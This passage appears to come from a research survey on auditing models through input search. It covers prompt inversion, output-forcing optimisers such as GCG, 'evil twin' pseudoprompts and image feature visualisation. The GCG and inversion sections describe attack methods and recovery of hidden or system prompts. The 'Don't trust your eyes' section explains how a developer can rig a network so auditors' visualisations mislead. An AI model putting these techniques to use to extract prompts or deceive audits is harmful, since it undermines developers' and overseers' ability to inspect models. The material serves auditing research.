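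| Output tokens observed | Recovered from text alone | Wrong among apparent successes, text alone | Recovered with one logit per token | Recovered with all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 78.6% | 11.6% | 99.1% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% | 43.8% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.1% |

With text alone, recovery fails for different reasons depending on the length of the output. When SODA had a single output token to work from, nearly all the inputs it found that reproduced the token were wrong. When it had 100 tokens, every input that reproduced them was the original, but the search found no such input in about five cases out of six. The 100 tokens contained enough information to identify these very short inputs, but the text objective gave the search too little guidance to reach them. The drop from 99.9% to 94.1% in the last column must also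 come from a harder search, because extra output can't remove information.

The zero in the bottom row probably doesn't hold for longer inputs. Three tokens are too few to contain a 100-token output, but a longer input can include the whole output and lead the model to repeat it. Skapars and colleagues found many such inputs in their 2024 experiments.

Input length is the main obstacle to recovery, even with full logits. SODA recovered 79.5% of the random inputs overall, including all of those with up to three tokens, 66.0% of those with eight and 13.6% of those with ten. On GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, it recovered 92.2% of five-token inputs and 0.3% of ten-token inputs. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and no ten-token inputs. With 100 restarts, it recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens. The next-best method in the main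 comparison recovered 19.7% of the random inputs, while GCG recovered 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. Given 25 tokens of output text without logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of inputs, and no other method recovered more than 1.7%.

### Why a fluency penalty makes little difference here

Skapars and colleagues also tested whether SODA does better when it prefers readable inputs. They added the input's negative log-probability under the audited model to the objective, with a weight of 0.009. This is the −log p(x) term from Bayes' rule, with the model itself as the prior. They used full logits throughout:

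| Hidden inputs | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories like those in the model's training data | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Reddit comments | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Random tokens | 79.5% | 75.3% |

The penalty slightly improved recovery when its assumption was true, but made it somewhat worse otherwise. Natural text was easier to recover even without the penalty, perhaps because the model's logits carry more information about the kind of text it was trained on.

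A prior has little influence when the data nearly determine the answer. This is why the first entry in the earlier Tikhonov example stayed close to 1 under every penalty. Suppose the true input is a random string with a negative log-probability of 100, and a more readable rival has 40. The penalty favours the rival by 0.009 × 60, or 0.54. But the rival's output probabilities also differ from the recorded ones, and if that difference adds more than 0.54 to the rival's score, the true input still scores better. The penalty hinders the recovery of random strings most because it is largest for them.

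An auditor who has only a made-up target string has no recorded logits to match. Under greedy decoding, the prior alone, however small its weight, then ranks the inputs that produce the string. The choice of prior can therefore matter in an audit even though its effects in the table are small.

### Models trained to guess the prompt

Researchers can train a second model to predict prompts from outputs, which avoids a new search for each output. Morris and colleagues first did this for next-token probabilities. They took more than two million prompts and recorded the probability that Llama-2 7B gave each of 32,000 possible next tokens after each prompt. They then trained a model with 222 million parameters to recover the prompt from those probabilities. It exactly recovered 26.6% of prompts it hadn't seen, and the figure for the chat version of Llama-2 was 23.4%. A similar model that read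 a single text response from the chat version recovered no prompts exactly.

Nazir and colleagues extended this method to many generation steps. Their version, PILS, compresses the probabilities at each step to roughly as many numbers as the hidden state contains, which makes it practical to use dozens of steps. With 64 steps, it recovered 51.1% of unseen prompts to Llama-2 Chat. The later steps help because models tend to echo the prompt as they answer, so a word from the end of a question may become clearly detectable only several tokens into the reply. The recovery rate was 60.5% on a separate set of coding prompts but only 13.0% on conversational requests. System prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, were much harder to recover.

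Text-only inverters have improved too. Ye and colleagues train an encoder to convert a response into a representation that the unchanged original model decodes into a prompt. Given one response per prompt, their method, Inv²A, exactly recovered 10.43% of user prompts, averaged over eight datasets. Given eight responses per prompt, it exactly recovered 0.40% of system prompts, although a language model judge scored those reconstructions 94 out of 100. Inverters of this kind are far better at recovering a prompt's meaning than its exact wording.

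*PTP* (previous-token prediction), from July 2026, has the target model generate 256 tokens from each token in its vocabulary, reverses the resulting sequences and trains a new model on them from scratch. The new model learns to predict which token came before the ones it has seen. After brief further training on 400 real prompts, it reads one response backwards and continues into the prompt. On 100 test prompts to a small Qwen chat model, it had an "exact" score of 64.77, compared with 17 for Llama-2 7B Chat. This score probably counts matching tokens. It can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would have perfect token overlap, which would make the average overlap at least 64.77, and it was 63.64.

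All these inverters learn from a collection of prompts or model-generated text, and that collection acts as a prior. Skapars and colleagues trained the same kind of inverter on three datasets and tested each version on children's stories, using 25 tokens of output text. Exact recovery was 29.4% after training on such stories, 8.9% after training on Reddit comments and 1.5% after training on random tokens. These differences may not come from the prior alone, because the inverter also learns from its training data how the model responds to that kind of text. Even so, assumptions about likely inputs seem to matter far more here than they did with full logits.

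### Checking a disputed output

A developer could use inversion to check a complaint like the one about the insulting quiz model. If SODA finds an input whose logits exactly match the recorded ones, that input is almost certainly the original. In tests with inputs of one to five tokens, SODA never accepted a wrong input, even when it searched at the wrong length.

However, a complaint usually includes only text. A developer has the logits only if it stored them, in which case it could have stored the prompt as well. A forged output has no logits. "Your face is ugly" is four tokens long in GPT-2's vocabulary. In the text-only tests on short random inputs, 92.0% of apparent successes were wrong when SODA was given three output tokens, and 78.6% were wrong when it was given five. An input that reproduces the insult would show that the model can produce it, but not that the user received it.

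More searching doesn't fix this. In their 2024 experiments, Skapars and colleagues started some searches from guesses by a trained inverter. The search favored inputs that made the output more probable, whether or not they were closer to the original. After it ran, inputs made the output at least as probable as the originals did in 83% of cases, up from 72%, but their word-overlap score with the originals fell from 19 to 15 out of 100.

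A failed search is also hard to interpret. The input may not exist, it may have a different length from the one the search assumed, or the search may have missed it. Skapars and colleagues suggest judging this from past success rates. With logits, SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so they argue that a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the output. But 90% is the chance of finding an input if one exists, and the confidence also depends on how likely such an input was before the search. If the developer thought it 50% likely, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9%, but if they thought it 90% likely, the probability is still 47%. For ten-token inputs, SODA finds only 13.6% even after 100,000 steps, so a failed search lowers a 50% probability only to 46%.

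These rates come from random inputs to a model with 33 million parameters, and Skapars and colleagues haven't tested SODA on models above 3 billion. The text objective also assumes greedy decoding, which is uncommon in deployed systems. If the system samples replies from the full distribution, every reply has some probability after every input, so no search could prove that the model never gave the disputed reply. The developer could at best show that that reply was very unlikely.

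## What does the search find when only the output counts?

An auditor who has made up the target output and only wants to force it can use the simplest search, which maximises only p_m(y|x). In practice, the search minimises the loss, −log p_m(y|x), which is 0 when the target is certain and 9.2 when its probability is one in 10,000. Several optimisers can do this if the auditor has the model's parameters. They differ mainly in how they handle tokens, which can't change by small amounts.

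### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works directly on token strings. It became known in 2023 as a way to attack chat models, but it is a general optimiser, and Bhargava and colleagues use it as one. It starts from a random string of fixed length. At each position, the gradient g of the loss shows how the loss would respond if the token's embedding moved slightly. Replacing token a, with embedding e_a, by token b should then change the loss by roughly

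(e_b − e_a) · g

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In Bhargava and colleagues' version, GCG shortlists the 128 most promising tokens for each position. It then builds 768 new strings, each with one swap at a random position, and runs the model on all of them. The string with the lowest true loss becomes the current string, and the process repeats. With 34 rounds, a search took about two minutes on a seven-billion-parameter model. ARCA also swaps single tokens, but it takes the positions in turn and averages gradients over several random tokens.

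Suppose the target is "Paris" and the current string is "lamp seven is", which gives "Paris" a probability of one in 10,000. With a batch of only four strings and invented figures, one step might look like this:

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True loss after the swap | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → Eiffel | −4.0 | 7.4 | 0.0006 |
| is → French | −3.5 | 9.9 | 0.00005 |
| lamp → France | −3.1 | 6.2 | 0.002 |
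| seven → capital | −2.4 | 5.1 | 0.006 |

The new string is "lamp capital is", although the gradient had ranked that swap last of the four. Gradients are reliable only for small changes, so GCG uses them only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on each one and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. "Lamp" will stay until another token in its place gives a lower loss, and that token needn't make any more sense.

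For strings of up to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues usually did better with a simpler method. They tried every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prefix, kept the best one, and then tried every token in front of it.

### Searching between the tokens

Another approach treats the embeddings as free numbers and lowers the loss by ordinary gradient descent. This optimization is easy, as one would expect from Jiang and Haghtalab's experiments, in which free embeddings produced even strings of random words. But the search must then replace each embedding with the nearest real token, and the best embeddings may lie far from any token. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that rounding a finished solution badly degrades it.

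Rounding after every step can instead keep the search from leaving its starting token. Suppose two tokens lie on a line at 0 and 1, and each step moves the embedding by 0.1. A search that starts at 0 moves to 0.1 and rounds back to 0 every time.

PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step it rounds this copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies the gradient to the unrounded copy. In the example, the copy moves to 0.1, 0.2 and so on while the rounded prompt stays at 0. When the copy reaches 0.6, the rounded prompt jumps to 1, and PEZ computes the next gradient there. Small steps add up in the unrounded copy, yet PEZ computes every gradient at a prompt that someone could type. The idea comes from research on training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

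Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find prompts that matched a given image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The prompts mixed real words with gibberish and the occasional emoji. One contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of its picture. Longer prompts always scored higher with CLIP, but prompts of about 16 tokens worked best in an image generator. Beyond that length, the search was apparently fitting peculiarities of CLIP.

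### Differentiating the whole model

*Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026) presents a method called DLMI. Like SODA, it gives every token at each position an adjustable score and feeds the model a weighted blend of tokens. A blend may work well even when none of its tokens would alone. DLMI reduces this risk by adding random noise to the scores before the softmax, so that each run of the model resembles a run on a string sampled from the current scores.

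DLMI divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which affects how close the resemblance is. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but in theory the gradients become erratic. At a high temperature, the gradients should be steadier, but they describe blends of tokens that nobody could type. DLMI learns a separate temperature for each position along with the scores. It also simplifies the task by giving the model the correct earlier tokens of the target when computing the loss for a later one.

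Denamganaï and Subr tested the method on targets ranging from very predictable to very improbable. To build a target, they had the model rank all possible next tokens, added one close to rank k to the text, and repeated this for up to 20 tokens. Setting k = 1 gives the most predictable text, while the model would essentially never write the text produced with k = 21. If every token ranks exactly 21st, none can have a probability above 1/21, so the probability of a 20-token text is below one in 10^26.

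With prompts of 80 tokens and 2,048 steps, the outputs matched the targets perfectly or almost perfectly on models with 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and the method still worked well as the targets became less likely. Other methods scored barely above 20% on the harder targets. The prompts shared well under 20% of their tokens with the targets, so they weren't just giving the model a text to repeat. The larger model was easier to steer. Prompts of ten tokens did worse, and the test used only 25 targets per model, but the results show that a target's low probability does little to stop a strong optimiser with a long prompt.

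### How pseudoprompts arise

None of these objectives rewards readable text, and nearly all strings are unreadable. If about 20 tokens could plausibly come next at each point in an ordinary sentence, only about 10^13 of GPT-2's 10^47 ten-token strings would be readable.

GCG's method of choosing swaps also makes natural questions harder to find. It shortlists replacement tokens without considering the neighbouring ones, so a swap is likely to break any grammar the string had. Getting from one sensible question to another usually means changing several words together, and the strings in between may score badly. A search that starts from random tokens can lower its loss step by step without ever coming near a sentence. If it does reach a natural question, it will still move to any jumble that scores slightly better. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG without a prior, many of the results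 were jumbles that made the answer far more probable than the real question did.

The best-known examples are "evil twins", unreadable strings that reproduce the effect of a particular natural prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took a natural prompt x*, sampled 100 outputs from a model, and looked for another prompt x that would lead to the same outputs. They measured the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

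KL(x*‖x) = average over y of [log p_m(y|x*) − log p_m(y|x)]

where the outputs y come from the original prompt. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. Since log p_m(y|x*) doesn't depend on x, minimising the divergence amounts to maximising the total log-probability of the sampled outputs, which GCG can do without knowing x*.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the search on Vicuna, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Its divergence from the original was 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 outputs, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. A typical output was about 80 times less likely after the search's prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These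 factors build up over all the tokens of an output, so a modest difference in style can produce a large factor.

A jumble can come closer to the original prompt than a sensible paraphrase does. Over 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than that guess in 92% of comparisons. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat the guess in only 54%. This doesn't show that gibberish works better than readable text, because the original prompt is readable and nothing can beat its score of zero.

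The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to several chat models of the time and asked GPT-4 whether each response answered the original prompt. It gave the top mark to 75 of the responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna. An accident of one model's parameters would be unlikely to carry over so often. However, these searches all started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and words left over from those guesses may explain some of the transfer.

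### Forcing an unlikely token

In the prefix tests described earlier, Bhargava and colleagues used targets that either came next in the Wikipedia passage or already ranked high with the model. They also tried targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, down to the very last token. On Falcon-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the results for the three kinds of target were:

| Target token | Forced with a prefix of at most ten tokens |
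|---|---|
| True next token in the passage | 97.2% |
| One of the 75 tokens ranked highest | 89.4% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.4% |

A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 has an average probability of one in 65,536, and most are much less likely than that. The search still found inputs that forced the model to output nearly half of the tokens drawn.

An auditor can use these rates to judge how strongly a success suggests that the model is inclined to write the output. If the true next token represents something the model is inclined to write and the evenly drawn token represents something it is not, a success is only about twice as likely for the first as for the second (0.972/0.464 ≈ 2.1). An auditor who initially put the chance that the model was inclined to give the output at 1% should therefore raise it to about 2% after a success.

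This is a rough guide, because the targets were single tokens. Longer targets are harder to force, and ARCA failed on most of its three-token targets, so a weak optimiser's success on a long target might be stronger evidence of a disposition. But DLMI forced 20-token texts that its models would essentially never write. If an optimiser succeeds on nearly every target, its successes don't show which behaviours are likely. Better optimisers therefore make success weaker evidence of a disposition, though they make failure more informative about what is possible.

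Among the evenly drawn tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could force, the required prefix length had almost nothing to do with the token's original ranking, except that very likely tokens never needed a long prefix. Needing a long prefix is therefore some evidence that an output doesn't come naturally to the model, but needing only a short one is little evidence either way.

### What the unreadable strings contain

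The star-formation twin is gibberish, yet it contains "of stars" and something close to "effect". Another twin, for a prompt requesting two ways to aerate soil, contains "aerate soil" and "ways", so such strings may be less arbitrary than they look.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied this question by taking pseudoprompts apart token by token. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, continue passages from Wikipedia, and excluded continuations that closely matched the original article because the model might have memorized them. They then used a variant of GCG to find ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main analysis covers 208 of these strings, each found within 50 rounds of search.

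The last token of the string matters most. Deleting it almost always changed the output, and almost no other token could replace it. It is also the part of the string that looks most like language. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in the model's training data, but the last token and the first token of the output form a pair about as common as those in natural text. For example, the string for a review that begins "The film is a mess" ended in a quotation mark.

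Many of the other tokens have no effect on the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens one by one for as long as the output stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or foreign characters, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. The unnecessary tokens are probably there because the length is fixed in advance and GCG has to fill every slot.

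The researchers replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common tokens, one at a time, to see what it contributed. About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes but the median was only 15, because the tokens fall into two groups. Fillers have hundreds of unrelated substitutes, although removing the fillers altogether changes the output. Keywords have only a few substitutes, which tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

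Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the model wrote that a city was the largest in Canada instead of Arizona. Such cases are rare, as only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. Among these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. This tendency is weak, but it suggests that parts of the string contribute separately to the output.

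The effect of these strings depends on the order of their tokens as well as on which tokens they contain. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and measured how much of the output survived using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.03, or to 0.06 when the last token stayed in place. Shuffling may change the output so much because it splits words that span several tokens and separates pairs that belong together.

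The researchers also labelled tokens by eye as important or replaceable. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the replaceable ones had a median of 15. Because they could see the output while labelling, this shows that people can partly explain a pseudoprompt after seeing what it does, but it doesn't show that they could predict its output.

The most telling result comes from applying the same operations to the original Wikipedia passages:

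| | Machine-made strings | Natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 10 tokens | 39 tokens |
| Share that could be shortened | 73% | over 99% |
| Overlap after shuffling all tokens (BLEU) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Overlap after shuffling all but the last (BLEU) | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On average, 61% of a natural passage could be deleted without changing the output, and what remained often read like a telegram. The last token was again by far the most important, and the rest included fillers and keywords. The natural passages were longer, which leaves more to delete, but 95% of them had tokens that could be deleted even among their last ten. On five other models, the share of machine-made strings that could be shortened ranged from 27% to 86%, and it was lowest for the only model trained to follow instructions.

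### Rare tokens and distinct activations

Other measurements clearly distinguish pseudoprompts from natural text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for evil twins on 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens, so that they could read the twins without guessing at word fragments.

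Removing one token at a time again showed that a single token has an outsized effect. On the models without chat training, that token was most often a punctuation mark, and the other influential tokens were mostly nouns. Both findings also hold for natural prompts. In one twin from the story model, removing the final full stop changed the model's behaviour by a KL divergence of 16.2, while removing the next most influential token, "Bee", changed it by 2.8.

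The twins contain more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts do, and they use tokens more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally frequent, the twins for a Pythia model scored 0.93 and the natural prompts 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned too little about rare tokens, and that these tokens may therefore produce stronger signals during the search. A simpler explanation is that most of any vocabulary consists of rare tokens, so a search that ignores frequency will pick them often.

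Twins also differ from natural prompts in the model's activations, the values of its individual units. At each layer, Melamed and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a simple classifier to tell twins from natural prompts. It was highly accurate even when it could use only a few units. Classifiers of the same kind did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random strings. This is surprising, because a random string should be at least as unfamiliar to the model as a twin. If the result holds up, the twin classifier was detecting something more specific than unfamiliar text.

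The units that best distinguish a twin from a natural prompt don't seem to be what makes the twin produce its output. In most layers, setting these units to zero changed the model's top ten predictions about as much after natural prompts as after twins. In the chat-trained models, the internal predictions for a twin and its natural counterpart started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. The model seems to process the two inputs in partly different ways but reach nearly the same output.

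### Accidents of the search, or ordinary processing?

These results support two explanations of pseudoprompts. They may be accidents of searching far from real text, where the model's behaviour means little. Or they may work because models process all text in a way that depends less on grammar than a human reader would expect.

The view that the strings are accidents explains their rare tokens, leftover junk and word pairs that occur nowhere in the training data, as well as the activations that make twins detectable. It also fits the finding by Melamed and colleagues (2023) that replacing random tokens with a single placeholder disrupted twins more than natural prompts. But it doesn't explain why the keywords are related to the output, why "Toronto" brings in Canada, or why twins work on models that weren't used in the search.

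Those observations make sense if models process pseudoprompts in the same way as ordinary text. A natural prompt also depends heavily on its last token and a few keywords, and much of the rest can be removed. GCG may find the parts that matter and fill the remaining positions with whatever lowers the loss. Rakotonirina and colleagues favour this account and suggest that models may rely on a simplified form of language, in which not every token has a grammatical role. The account doesn't predict that a classifier could pick out the twins so easily. It has also had little testing on large models, since neither research group used models with more than 12 billion parameters.

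The accounts are compatible if the search explains which string is found and the model's ordinary processing explains why that string works. Parts of a pseudoprompt can therefore be informative to an auditor, even though the success of the whole string is weak evidence that the model is disposed to produce the output. The last token often only sets up the first word of the output. A keyword with few substitutes is a better lead, because it points to a subject that the model associates with the output. The auditor can write ordinary questions on that subject and see how often the model gives the same output.

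## What did the same search show in image models?

Researchers searched for inputs to image classifiers years before anyone proposed auditing large language models this way. An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Pixels can change by small amounts, so the search avoids the rounding problems that tokens cause. It still returned nonsense images, which suggests that discrete tokens aren't the only cause of pseudoprompts.

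### Following the gradient uphill

Activation maximisation looks for the image that makes one unit of a network respond most strongly. The unit can be a class score or one of the network's internal units. The search usually starts from random noise x and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where f(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. The network's parameters stay fixed and only the image changes. In a survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this to the way neuroscientists look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire. The method dates from 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same step.

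Without a regularizer, the result is mostly noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used gradient ascent to produce images that a classifier assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence, though people mostly couldn't recognise anything in them. This can happen because small changes to many pixel values add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Moving each one by a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the activation by about 1,500, but nobody would notice the change in the image.

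Nguyen and colleagues offer a broader explanation. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a class given an image, so it only has to divide the space of all images into regions. The region for "lion" can be far larger than the part of it that contains pictures of lions. A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount strange images, so the problem is again a missing prior.

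Some of the images, evolved by random mutation and selection, contained features of the target class. One for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Similarly, pseudoprompts often contain keywords related to the output. Some images also transferred between models. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label that GoogLeNet did.

### Smoothness, shifts and frequencies

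The first remedies relied on simple facts about photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, penalised differences between them. Their total-variation penalty adds up, over all pixels,

((x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²)^(β/2)

where x_right and x_below are the neighbouring values. With β = 1 the images had isolated spikes, while β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. They also limited the brightness of pixels, because in some networks simply increasing the contrast increases every activation.

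They tested the penalty by reconstructing photographs from a network's internal activations. A strong penalty made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but had little effect on those from deep layers. Early layers retain nearly the whole image, so the penalty can only pull the reconstruction away from the data, whereas deep layers retain less, so the penalty determines more of the result. Thirteen people compared reconstructions and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred some penalty at every layer tested, and a strong one for very deep layers. This shows that the penalty made the images easier to understand, but not that the images described the network more accurately.

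*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees before each step of the search. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel stops working after a small shift, but a picture of a dog remains recognizable.

Olah and colleagues also changed the variables of the search, adjusting the strengths of waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that form large areas of light and dark to fine ones that form detail and noise. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, so they scaled the strengths to let the search change broad waves more quickly than fine ones. This affects which solution the search reaches first, but leaves the objective and its best solutions unchanged. They couldn't tell whether the change acted as a regularizer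 or only sped up the search, but it reduced the noise even when they turned off every other regularizer.

A readable image can still mislead if it shows only one of the things that activate a unit. One unit appeared to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs supported this interpretation, and the unit also responded to a spoon with a similar texture.

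### Generator networks

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced these hand-made rules with a learned prior. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Its training had taught it to reconstruct photographs from the internal activations of a classifier called CaffeNet, and to make the results hard to distinguish from real photographs. The search then looks for the code c that maximises

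f(G(c)) − λ‖c‖

where G(c) is the generated image and λ is a small weight. It can return only images that the generator can draw. Many of the results looked almost like photographs. A follow-up from the same year, *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, added a prior on the code.

Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit in the audited network and how recognisable the image was. Activation strength therefore couldn't explain why some images looked more meaningful than others.

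### Does the picture show the model or the prior?

A strong enough prior makes any search result look meaningful. If the generator can draw only plausible scenes, the search will return one even for a unit that responds to something no photograph contains. Olah and colleagues raised this concern about learned priors, and it applies equally to prompt searches that use a language model as the prior.

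Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the photographs for the third. They then applied the same generator to all three. It usually produced whole objects in natural colours for ordinary classes, but cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail for altered ones. The generator had learned from normal photographs, so these oddities must have come from the classifiers.

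This is good evidence that the prior didn't supply everything, but the evidence is strongest for features that the prior disfavours. The paper also describes an image for the "lawn mower" unit that contained grass, and suggests that the unit had learned to respond to grass. A generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might have added the grass anyway, and the test with altered classes can't rule this out. The generator also had an unusual advantage because it was trained on CaffeNet's own activations. Image quality fell when Nguyen and colleagues used it on networks with different designs.

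### Pictures that a developer can fake

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make activation maximisation produce a picture unrelated to what a unit normally responds to. They built a small circuit around a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during a search. The circuit passes on the signal from a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and from a unit that responds to doughnuts when the input is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in normal use, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut.

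The detector was right 99.49% of the time on new images. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. In another network, they manipulated the visualisations without a detector by adding components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any level a photograph causes, which happens only during the search. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

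A language-model developer might be able to do something similar, since Melamed and colleagues trained an accurate classifier to tell evil twins from natural prompts by their activations. The problem can also appear without cheating. Geirhos and colleagues took an unmodified network, made a picture for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

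They also proved a theorem about what a maximum can reveal. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two activations are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. No other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. The information doesn't even guarantee a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger guarantees require much stronger knowledge, such as a tight limit on how fast the activation can change from one image to the next.

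Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on these pictures, and that researchers should use them to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the comparison with photographs covered only one visualisation method and the last layer of one network. The experiment with altered classes also shows that pictures can reflect what particular networks have learned. Still, these points support using the pictures only to form hypotheses.

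### Changing the model instead of the search

Another way to avoid noise is to train the network to ignore it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training minimises

average over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)]

where L is the loss and δ is a change to the image no larger than ε. At each step, the training program finds the small change that hurts the classifier most, then adjusts the classifier to withstand it. A unit that adds up thousands of tiny pixel changes, like the one in the earlier example, would do badly under this training.

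Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran activation maximisation on adversarially robust networks without adding a regularizer. The search produced recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting images. On ordinary networks, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to interpret.

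The researchers also changed one photograph until a network's internal representation of it matched that of a second, target photograph. In an ordinary network, the representations could match almost perfectly while the first photograph looked practically unchanged. In an adversarially trained network, the changed photograph came to look like the target, even when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

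Engstrom and colleagues describe this training as a prior on the features that a network learns, since it makes the network ignore changes that people also ignore. The regularization therefore comes from the model's training instead of the search. If a client will deploy the adversarially trained network, an auditor can use the pictures without worrying about a separate image prior. But an auditor of an ordinary network would have to retrain it and would then be examining a different model. Retraining would also remove the ordinary network's sensitivity to invisible changes, which the auditor may need to report.

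### A language counterpart

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tried to bring a related idea to text. To next-token prediction they added a second training task, in which the gradient of the loss at an input token's embedding must identify that token. The total loss is

L = (loss for predicting the next tokens) + 2 × (loss for recovering input tokens from the gradients)

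The researchers trained several versions of a small three-layer model on children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and compared them. To test inversion, they hid the beginning of a text and recovered it one token at a time from the continuation. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better.

| | Ordinary training | Best inverse-trained version at recovery |
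|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the hidden tokens (F1) | 19.7% | 21.2% |
| Tokens correct in the right position | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 95.9% | 82.8% |
| Perplexity of successful GCG strings | 17,344 | 10,929 |

The gain in recovery is tiny, and every other version had worse overlap than ordinary training. GCG succeeded less often, but its strings remained gibberish. The natural texts had a perplexity of about 44. One version cut GCG's success rate to 0.8%, which Gabrielli and colleagues say needs further investigation. This training may have made the gradients useless to GCG without removing the strings that work.

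Robust training changed the search's results in image models far more than inverse training did in text models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the inverse-trained models were very small and, unlike Engstrom and colleagues' networks, weren't trained on worst-case inputs.

### An audit of CLIP

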